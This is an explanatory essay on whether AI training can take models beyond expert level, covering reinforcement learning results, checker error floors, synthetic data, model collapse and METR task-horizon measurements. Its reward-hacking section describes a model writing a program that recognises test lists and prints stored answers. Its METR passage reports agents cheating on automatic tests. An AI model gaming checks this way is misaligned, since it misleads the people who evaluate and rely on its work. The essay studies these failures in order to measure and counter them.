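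Results vary widely between experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a decline in a 14-billion-parameter model and concludes that reinforcement learning does not expand ability. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports a large gain in writing formal specifications for programs. The trained model solved 33 problems that its predecessor did not, and missed only one that its predecessor solved. The clearest gain is in *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), where Sun, Cao and colleagues used puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so that no model could have seen it before.

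| Experiment | Attempts per problem | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, standard method, 500 mathematics problems | 256 | 96.2% | 93.0% |
| *What Broke & Why* | 64 | 66.7% | 63.3% |
| *AuXSpec* | 256 | 85.7% | 96.3% |
| Sun and colleagues, one family of puzzles | 128 | 0% | 100% |

Sun and colleagues could not train their model on pass or fail scores alone, because it never passed. They first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to pass or fail. For about 450 more training steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the model found a strategy that worked, and its success rate rose to nearly 100%. In separate tests, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar problems, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

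Making a model more reliable at skills it already has can let it solve new problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes this to errors compounding over a chain of reasoning. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a twenty-step solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the solution about one time in eight. It can then solve a problem that it would almost certainly have failed in 256 attempts before training, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

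A longer reinforcement learning run can also teach a model something a shorter one could not. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on a game in which a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures it is better to try a hammer. When the games the models imitated showed this switch in at most one of every 232 decisions, none of 90 reinforcement learning runs learned it. At the one-in-232 rate, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times as much training. The best predictor of whether a run would learn the switch was how many groups of attempts would contain at least one success with the hammer. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning it.

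The strictest analysis, Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), supports the sceptics. It compared 20 publicly released models with the models they had started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or being right more often on problems the earlier model sometimes solved. Problems the earlier model had got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models solved, only 3.5% held up when Yang reran the models or read the solutions. But all 20 models had trained on competition mathematics, and most had seen little or no physics, so the physics result is weak evidence of what they could have learned from physics problems.

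The gain looks more substantial on tasks that take many steps. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that trained models kept their lead over the base models however many attempts the models were allowed. The trained models' individual decisions were no better on average, and the improvement was in recovering from mistakes. Starting from the same error in a programming task, the trained model went on to succeed 38.5% of the time and the base model 22.9%.

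The experiments suggest that ordinary training on pass-or-fail answers mostly makes a model more reliable, and that new abilities need something extra, such as partial credit or much longer training. A few worked examples can also produce new abilities. Cai and colleagues gave models 20 examples near the edge of their ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Above the level of the best experts, however, experts could not supply those examples, so they would have to come from another source.

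Nearly all of this evidence comes from models much smaller than today's leading ones. Even if the sceptics are right about training, they haven't shown that the limit is at expert level. If a base model finds the right answer once in 256 attempts and a checker can recognise it, together they can solve the problem even if no expert could.

### The errors that a checker lets through

A model that learns from a checker is limited by the wrong answers the checker accepts. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and the checker accepts a tenth of those. The errors it catches make up 18% of all answers, and training can reduce these. Training treats the remaining 2% as correct, so it doesn't fix them. If training removed every error the checker caught, 2% of answers would still be wrong, but every answer would pass the checker.

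In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) give the general formula for this floor as the starting error rate multiplied by the share of errors the checker accepts. They treat it as a rough upper estimate because a model that learns to avoid the errors the checker catches may also stop making some that the checker misses.

Researchers studied a common way to save money, in which a cheap model answers questions, a second model checks the answers, and a stronger model replaces the rejected ones. The replacements then become training examples for the cheap model. The researchers used mathematics problems with known solutions but hid the solutions from the checker, so they could count how many wrong answers it accepted.

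The share of errors that the same checker accepted rose from 12% for the smallest model to 55% for one with 14 billion parameters. The larger models' mistakes were more convincing. This makes it harder to surpass experts with a fixed checker, because the checker misses a larger share of errors as the model improves, although the model may also make fewer errors.

On harder problems, a stronger checker reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%. But it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected some correct ones too.

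When Rajput and colleagues ran the full training loop, the checker's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate rose from 14% to as high as 32%. Every other version of the training they tried also made the model worse, so they couldn't measure the floor in a real language model. But they did show that a checker can miss a severe decline.

In a simulation of a loop that works, the model started with 44% of its answers wrong, and the checker accepted 76% of those, which puts the estimated floor on the error rate at 33%. Training on corrected answers brought the error rate down to 25%. When accepted answers also became training examples, the error rate stopped falling at 30%, because the model was learning from its own undetected mistakes as if they were correct. With a perfect checker, no errors reached the user. Using four checkers that missed different errors lowered the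 floor from 25% to 14%, but required four times as much checking.

Reinforcement learning probably resembles the version that reached only 30%, because it also makes accepted answers more likely. The floor disappears when the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as in Go, and nearly disappears for proofs in Lean.

### Reward hacking

Errors below the floor remain because nothing corrects them. In reward hacking, the model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted, and training then increases the errors. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list, and the checker tries the program on five lists. A program that recognises those five lists and prints stored answers will get full marks, although it can't sort any other list. If the model produces such a program once, training makes it more likely to do so again.

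The danger is greatest on hard problems. If one attempt in a thousand is a real solution and one in a hundred is a trick that the checker accepts, the algorithm will reward about ten tricks for every real solution. As the trick becomes more common, the group's average score rises, so a real solution exceeds the average by less. Once nine attempts in ten use the trick successfully, a real solution scores only about 0.1 above the average, the same as the trick.

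The 2% in the earlier example is therefore not a safe estimate. It assumes that the checker keeps accepting a tenth of the wrong answers, but reward hacking shifts the model towards wrong answers that pass. Rajput and colleagues cite earlier research in which models were trained against an imitation of human preferences, and their scores kept rising after their true quality had begun to fall.

Scores can also rise for harmless reasons that have little to do with ability. Checkers for mathematics problems often require the final answer in a particular place and format. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any box, the base model's scores improved on every test. They concluded that part of the apparent gain from brief reinforcement learning comes from learning to present answers as the checker expects.

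AlphaZero didn't have this problem because it was trained only to win under the rules, so any trick that won was good play. Most checkers are substitutes for a goal that people can't test completely, such as a program that works on every list. Developers who discover a trick can add a test that catches it. This becomes harder above the level of the best experts, because real solutions are rare and there may be nobody who can tell a trick from a discovery.

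## Making training data that experts cannot supply

A checker can score a model's answers, but it doesn't supply the problems, or the worked examples that get a model started. So far people have supplied most of both. Forethought distinguishes three ways in which the supply of training data can fall short:

- **Quantity:** developers need more of a kind of data they already have.
- **Quality:** the data teaches the right skills, but at too low a level.
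- **Coverage:** the data leaves some skills out altogether.

In medicine, for example, a developer might need more case notes of the usual quality, notes by better diagnosticians, or a record of how surgeons move their hands, which case notes don't contain. The sceptical argument is mainly about data quality, because experts can't demonstrate work better than their own, but most of the public debate has been about quantity.

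### How much human text is left

Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A hundred tokens make about 80 English words. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) puts the stock of public human-written text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. If the trends of that time continued, developers would use all of it before 2030, and plausibly before 2027.

In 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens and expected it to run out between 2026 and 2032. Two findings explain most of the change. Carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Models can also train on the same text several times with little harm, which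 raised it another two to five times.

Models write a growing share of the new text on the web. A Pew Research Center analysis of nearly half a million English-language pages found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of those published since ChatGPT's launch (Linford, 2026, *A third of the new web is now machine-written*). Toohey (2026) reports in *AI companies are buying up old books to escape their own AI slop* that one firm now offers AI companies printed books from before 2022 as a source of purely human writing.

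More expert-written text probably wouldn't take a model past the experts. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, a 2023 essay, imagines a physics student who reaches the limits of current knowledge after 20 textbooks. Reading 200 wouldn't give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because the other 180 mostly repeat what she knows. The essay predicts that AI will level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason. That prediction depends on models learning only from records of what people already know, but developers now put much of their effort into other kinds of data.

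### What AI companies buy from experts

Some experts produce demonstrations. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes similar work by lawyers, who both teach AI models and grade them.

Other experts write rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer must contain. A computer can test whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on substitutes for such tests. One former journalist joined several hundred people who wrote questions that a user might ask, then ideal answers, then the criteria that made each answer ideal. Each task took hours. An automatic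 grader, often another model, can then apply the criteria to new answers.

Experts also help build practice environments, where a model can attempt a task and receive a score. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry, describe an imitation of Airbnb where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. SemiAnalysis puts the price of a copied website at about $20,000, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack.

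All this work extracts skill that people already have. A demonstration is only as good as the person giving it. A rubric can reward an answer that its writer couldn't have produced, but only for merits the writer knew to look for. An environment copied from existing software teaches a model to rebuild what people have built.

If a model never completes a task, environment builders also have to work out whether the task is possible. One founder told Barber and Denain that it may not be, unless another person has solved it without help. No person can solve tasks beyond the level of the best experts, so the builder needs some other proof that a solution exists.

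Experts also become scarce before they run out. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for leading AI developers, needs red teamers, who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses. He told Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire".

According to Forethought, filtering out bad text and hiring better experts have moved training data closer to the human-quality ceiling, but to go above it, developers have to make better data than any they can collect.

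### Turning long thinking into training data

A model usually does better when it has longer to think, so developers can train its successor to reach the same results quickly. This training step is called distillation. Repeating it gives a loop that Forethought calls iterated distillation and amplification:

1. The current model works on a problem at length, trying several approaches and checking its steps.
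2. A selection step keeps the best result and discards the others.
3. The next model trains on the results that were kept, until it can produce work of that quality with little thinking.
4. That model thinks at length about harder problems, and the loop starts again.

AlphaGo Zero learned in much this way, with looking ahead in the place of long thinking.

How much the loop can improve the model depends on step 2, the selection step. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and this step keeps the most common answer from 25 attempts. The model is right 60% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, so its overall accuracy is 54%. One round of the loop raises this to about 64%, and a second raises it to about 70%. Further rounds add nothing, because the model now gives the wrong answer nearly every time on the remaining 30% of questions.

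If a checker accepts only right answers, the 40% of attempts at the harder questions that were right become training data that the next model can learn from. The loop can continue while longer thinking still sometimes produces a right answer that the checker can identify.

More computing power can't make up for a missing check. Makrehchi (2025), in *Reverse Supervision at Scale*, considers a developer with a small set of examples that have trusted labels and a large set that has none. The developer could guess labels for the large set, train a model on them, test it on the small set, and try new guesses until the model does well. With two possible labels, each additional unlabeled example doubles the number of combinations to search, as each yes-or-no choice did in Yueksel's calculation. A computer a thousand times faster could therefore handle only about ten more examples in the same time.

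Makrehchi concludes that AI models can amplify a small core of trusted labels but can't do without one. The calculation assumes blind guessing, and a language model guesses far better than that, so it is little help in estimating how large the core must be. But the trusted labels, like the checker in the loop, bring in information about which answers are right.

### Problems built to be checked

A developer can make sure a problem has a checkable answer by starting from the answer. For example, a developer who multiplies two large primes already knows the factors of the product, and one who removes part of a working program can use the program's tests to check a replacement. Such problems can be too hard for any person to solve. But since somebody already had the answer, solving them gives the model practice without producing a new result.

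An expert can also set a problem whose answer nobody knows, as long as they could check a proposed answer. Forethought counts a successful attempt at such a problem as data above the human-quality ceiling, because no person could have produced it. Forethought considers this gap between solving and checking the main reason data quality won't stop improving at the ceiling. Transformer describes how models can set problems too. In mathematics, a model can write many problems, keep those whose answers check out, and pass them on as training data for later models.

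A small amount of human-made material can yield far more training data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, learned to reason from tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems with checkable answers, and generated trillions of tokens attempting them, or roughly 100,000 for each human one. Developers also reuse successful attempts as worked examples, according to Barber and Denain, so a model's discoveries can serve as the demonstrations that experts can no longer supply at its level.

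In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or more than 36 trillion a year, so quantity is unlikely to be the lasting problem. Finding problems of the right difficulty is harder. Barber and Denain's interviewees want a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time at first, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. As models improve, somebody or something has to keep setting harder problems that are still worth solving.

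### Model collapse and the value of old text

Training models on other models' writing can also make them worse. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov and colleagues (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second model on the first one's output, and repeated this for several generations. The later models lost the rarer content and gradually began to write nonsense. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued it with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

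Rare content disappears first because of chance. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a thousand new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%.

If that happens, the next model never reads about the disease, and nor does any model after it.

The experiment discarded the human text after the first round, which developers have no reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the models declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues added each round's output to the old data instead of replacing it. For a simple statistical model, they proved that the error then never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value, whereas it grows in proportion to the number of rounds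 if each round replaces the data.

Forethought wrote in September 2026 that, with current methods, training on purely synthetic data (data that a model produced) often works less well than mixing in some human data. Checking the synthetic data isn't always enough, since the models that Rajput and colleagues trained on checked answers still got worse.

The risk of model collapse therefore justifies keeping human text and selecting synthetic text carefully, but it does little to show that AI will stop at expert level. Old text preserves what people knew. Training data better than human text must still come from selection by a reliable check or from observations of the world.

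### Data from experiments

Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials in search of a good light bulb filament, an example Understanding AI uses to show how much of invention is trial and error. Each test gave him information that no expert could have supplied. Silver and Sutton want AI to learn from this kind of data. Its quality isn't limited by human expertise, because a material conducts electricity the same way whoever chose it.

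Learning from real-world trials can be slow. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games against itself within days, but a self-driving car can't safely make millions of mistakes on the road. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which found that self-driving cars have taken decades to develop because safety and practical constraints limit how fast each new version can learn. An AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing.

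Developers can make more training data from some kinds of recorded experience. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, describes a project that turned about 1,900 hours of first-person video of people into more than 18,000 hours of training data for robots. The conversion increases the quantity and coverage of the data. But people performed all the actions in the original footage, so the conversion alone doesn't show a robot how to do anything better than they did.

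### Does the ceiling only slow progress down?

Forethought argues that progress would slow at the ceiling but not stop during a software intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI, so each advance helps produce the next. Above the ceiling, there is no better human data to draw on for any improvement. Because this applies equally to every step, each should take longer by about the same proportion.

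Forethought gives an example in which AI would otherwise need four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If the lack of human data makes each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes a month and a half, so the second is still much quicker. Forethought would be surprised if the slowdowns from data more than doubled the length of the whole process.

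The acceleration depends on the handicap staying the same. If the first step took 50% longer but the second took six times as long, both would take six months and progress would not accelerate. The handicap could grow if good data becomes harder to recognise as models improve, and the fixed checker that Rajput and colleagues used did miss a larger share of errors from larger models.

Progress could also speed up once data passes the ceiling. Forethought considers the possibility that data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, in which case current progress already includes the slowdown. Forethought thinks a sudden change is more likely, because collecting good data and constructing it are different activities. But it also notes that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. Few measurements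 support any of this. Ho and Whitfill, at Epoch AI, argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion relies on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

The argument is also more convincing for AI research than for other fields. An AI company can watch its models do AI research, see where they fail and test a remedy, which it can't do with a ten-year drug trial or a war.

### The paradigm tax

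Training data about a new discovery is scarce because nobody has written about it yet. Forethought calls the resulting disadvantage a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If an AI invented a successor, models could learn about it only from that AI's own few papers. A model might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on those it had invented itself.

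Models have poor sample efficiency, meaning they need a lot of data to acquire a skill. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. By Forethought's figures, large language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. Human researchers would need far fewer examples of a new technique than a model would before they could work with it.

Forethought expects AI companies to be able to overcome the shortage of examples of a new technique. A model could write millions of varied examples of the technique in use, or researchers could find training methods that need less data. The first approach works only if synthetic examples teach nearly as well as human ones, and at present they often don't. The second requires a real improvement in sample efficiency, and Forethought admits it is unclear how much language models have improved on this so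 far.

A more serious objection, from one reader of the essay, is that researchers need good judgement about which ideas to pursue, and in a changing field they have to keep updating it from very few examples. An AI that learns poorly from few examples might therefore be unable to do the research that would fix that weakness. Forethought responds to a similar worry by suggesting that people could keep doing the parts of the work with little data, while AI used constant checking and very long thinking to compensate. It is unclear whether that would be enough, and in the meantime the AI would still depend on experts.

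In the long run, AI may have an advantage over human experts. No person can have ten years' experience of a technique invented last month, but thousands of copies of a model could practise it at once.

### Does skill carry over from checkable tasks?

Even a perfect supply of mathematics problems wouldn't help a model much with law or management unless the skill carried over. Tests also cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* found that 29 public AI benchmarks covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a standard list of American jobs, or about 5%. Mercor has an interest in showing gaps because it sells expert data, and its count leaves out companies' private tests.

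Experiments on transfer have given mixed results. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 models given extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other areas. The researchers then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other areas, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged its general abilities.

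In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), Cheng and colleagues assembled 92,000 checkable problems from six fields and studied where skill carries over. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on problems from other fields. They needed practice in the field itself to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. Unlike these three fields, mathematics, programming and science are common in the text that models are trained on before reinforcement learning. This suggests that practice in one field mostly helps a model use what it has already learned about another.

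The 2026 evidence on whether training in mathematics helps in other fields is no more encouraging. Yang's models had trained on competition mathematics, and almost none of their apparent new successes in physics held up. One founder also told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that training on them doesn't transfer as well as training on other tasks.

These experiments mostly measured transfer between fields that have answer keys. It is much harder to test whether mathematics training improves a model's legal strategy, because legal strategy has no answer key. Training a model on legal strategy directly is hard for the same reason.

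### Practice against better learning

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) expects transfer to remain weak. He argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that for most work the practice data doesn't exist. The internet has many descriptions of how to negotiate or run a company, but few step-by-step records of people doing it. Training on such descriptions is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. Reed thinks better sample efficiency wouldn't solve the problem, because even a model that needs a thousand times less data still needs some.

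Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand. It may only be getting better at its own test. His title refers to this danger through Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. He points out that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a well-known programming benchmark. Some information also doesn't exist in advance, such as what customers will want from a product nobody has offered them yet.

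Forethought replies that critics confuse trained models with learning methods. A network trained on chess is useless at Go, but AlphaZero, the method that produced it, can master both games. Developers created the Transformer for text, but it also worked for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, yet people can use it to study string theory. So an AI that found a highly efficient way to learn from digital tasks could probably apply it to other work. Developers could check this along the way, for example by testing whether a method that worked on mathematics also worked on accounting software or an online game.

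AlphaZero is evidence for both sides, because its learning method transferred between games, but it still had to learn each game from the beginning, with rules that decided who had won. A learning method that transfers reduces the practice needed in a new field, but the system still needs some practice and some sign of success.

Forethought thinks collecting the practice data could be quick. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would produce about 300 years of experience. Reed told Transformer that even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, did this and explained their work, the first attempt would fail and the delays would add up to years. Companies may also refuse to share knowledge that gives them an advantage, although Forethought expects them to sell it at the right price.

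Such recordings show people working at a human level, so the human-quality ceiling applies to them too, which is a bigger obstacle to exceeding experts than speed. To learn which of two good surgeons made the better decision, or whether both were wrong, a model would also need to know what happened to the patients. Reed accepts that AI could eventually become superintelligent by working in the real economy, where it would get this kind of feedback, so his disagreement with Forethought is largely about how long that would take. A better learning method or more practice would help little in a field where the results never become clear.

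## How small errors and invented assumptions build up in long work

A model with excellent training data can still fail at a long task, because one mistake may spoil the result. Supervising experts catch many of these mistakes along the way. Premise 3 of the sceptical argument is that AI relies on experts for this help, and premise 5 is that nobody could provide it for work above the level of the best experts. How much losing this help would matter depends on how fast errors build up and what else can catch them.

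### The basic calculation

Call e the chance that a model makes an error on any one step. If the steps are independent, nothing repairs an error and any error ruins the result, the chance that n steps all succeed is

(1 − e)^n.

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an error rate of 1%. Its chance of completing 200 steps is

0.99^200 ≈ 13%.

Now add a checker that examines every step and catches 95% of errors, and let the model fix whatever the checker catches. The remaining error rate is 5% of 1%, or 0.05% per step, and the chance of success becomes

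0.9995^200 ≈ 90%.

This assumes that the checker has some chance of catching every error. Suppose instead that it can never see a fifth of them. Those errors stay at 0.2% per step, while the checker cuts the other 0.8% to 0.04%. Together they make 0.24%, so the chance of success is

0.9976^200 ≈ 62%.

A better checker of the same kind would add little. Even if it caught every detectable error, hidden errors would remain in 0.2% of steps, and the model would complete 200 steps only 67% of the time. Hidden errors matter more as the work gets longer. Over 2,000 steps, the model with the 95% checker succeeds 37% of the time if there are no hidden errors, and less than 1% of the time if a fifth of errors are hidden.

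### Where the formula misleads

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which can greatly change how many the model completes. If the model never makes a mistake on half of all 200-step tasks and has a 2% error rate per step on the other half, its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 51% of tasks instead of 13%. It finishes all the easy tasks and about 2% of the hard ones.

Many errors are also harmless. A misspelt comment in a program doesn't affect what the program does, and a historian can get a minor date wrong without weakening the main argument. If only one error in four affects the result, the model in the first calculation has a 61% chance of completing 200 steps.

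In some work, feedback corrects errors as they build up. A navigator who estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading adds a little error every hour, but can replace the whole estimate after sighting a lighthouse. Programmers get similar help when a faulty program stops and shows the line that failed. Models can learn to use such signals. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly improved their models' ability to recover from mistakes.

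The formula can also be too optimistic, because it treats errors at each step as independent. One early mistake can make many later steps wrong.

### Why an invented assumption is worse than a slip

When a model lacks a piece of information, it often assumes something plausible and carries on. For example, a model forecasting a company's sales from a spreadsheet that doesn't name the currency might assume every figure is in dollars, although the French office reported in euros. The totals, the growth rates and the advice about where to open a new shop would then all depend on that assumption.

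An arithmetic slip tends to create an inconsistency, such as a column that no longer adds up, but the assumption about dollars creates none because every later step uses it. Anyone who repeats the sums will get the same totals, and may therefore trust the report more.

Errors like this belong to the fifth that the checker could never detect. A second model trained on much the same text is likely to miss them too, because it will tend to fill the gap in the same way. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both, but if they miss exactly the same errors, 10% still get through.

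Today's models make the same mistakes much more often than their different makers might suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. So replacing a weak checker with a strong one may reduce the number of missed errors but make those that remain harder for any other model to find.

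Information from outside the model's training works better. A phone call to the French office or a single invoice would settle the currency question. Simple software can also do some of this checking, such as confirming that a quoted sentence appears in the cited document. Asking a model to list its assumptions before it starts takes little effort, but it will catch only those the model identifies as assumptions.

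### One wrong sign and three papers

On October 7, 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because of a single sign error. They were among 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that OpenAI had published the day before. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and the construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

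Writing a minus instead of a plus is an ordinary slip, but it acted as an invented assumption in the two papers that relied on the construction. If those papers took the construction as given, a reader could have confirmed every later step in them without finding the error. Checking a proof in Lean would have exposed it, because Lean also checks everything the proof relies on.

The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026) ("OpenAI withdraws three mathematics papers over a sign error") that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions and dependencies. The three withdrawals amount to about 0.4% of the collection, but this is a poor estimate of its true error rate, because it counts only errors found within a day.

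When several papers rely on the same earlier result, an error in that result can make them all fail. If ten papers each have an independent 5% chance of containing a fatal error, the chance that at least half of them fail is about one in 16,000. If all ten instead rest on one earlier result that has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 5% chance that they all fail. A model that builds on its own results faster than anyone checks them will produce many papers that depend on the same unchecked result.

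### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known measurements of how well AI handles long work. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent (a model with tools that works through many steps on its own) attempt each task six times, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes people. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

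The horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than the agent's running time, since agents typically finish much faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving a thousand one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

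By this measure, progress has been very fast. A forum user reported in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. In March 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

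The exact lengths are much less certain than the growth. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the earlier collection take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The November update has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates.

In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), forum user ErnestScribbler varied how METR handles human completion times. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

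Cheating causes a larger problem. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Its tasks have automatic tests, so a successful cheat is a false accept. Human reviewers examine suspicious runs to find such cases, so people still catch errors even in one of the most carefully checked kinds of long work.

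### Real work is less tidy

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Its researchers have found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they are scored on the overall quality of their work instead of only on whether it passes the tests.

OpenAI's records of its staff's work support the same conclusion. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far shorter than the work-week horizon on METR's tasks. Success also varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved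 writing the code that serves models to users.

The gap looks wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used company data to estimate 80% horizons for real research work. Faisal reports estimates of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart for comparable models were 41 and 33 times as long.

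Some of this gap may come from tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection Naam addresses in a reply to critics. If 15% of the tasks that employees hand over are impossible or too vague to complete, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks, so the factors of 33 and 41 probably exaggerate the difference in ability, though they still describe what an employee who hands over a task can expect.

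Agents also struggle when a long task has no automatic test. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Newer models did, however, reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it.

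### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the compounding formula to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a person would need to complete it. The agent's success rate would then halve with each fixed increase in task length, as in radioactive decay. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

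This model makes high reliability very expensive. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, since

log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 ≈ 0.32,

and the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth. For GPT-5, that would mean 44 minutes at 80% reliability and two minutes at 99%.

The measured 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, so GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than a constant risk per minute implies. In METR's breakdown of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant risk would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. This suggests that much of the failure came from tasks the model could not do at all, and had little to do with errors building up over time.

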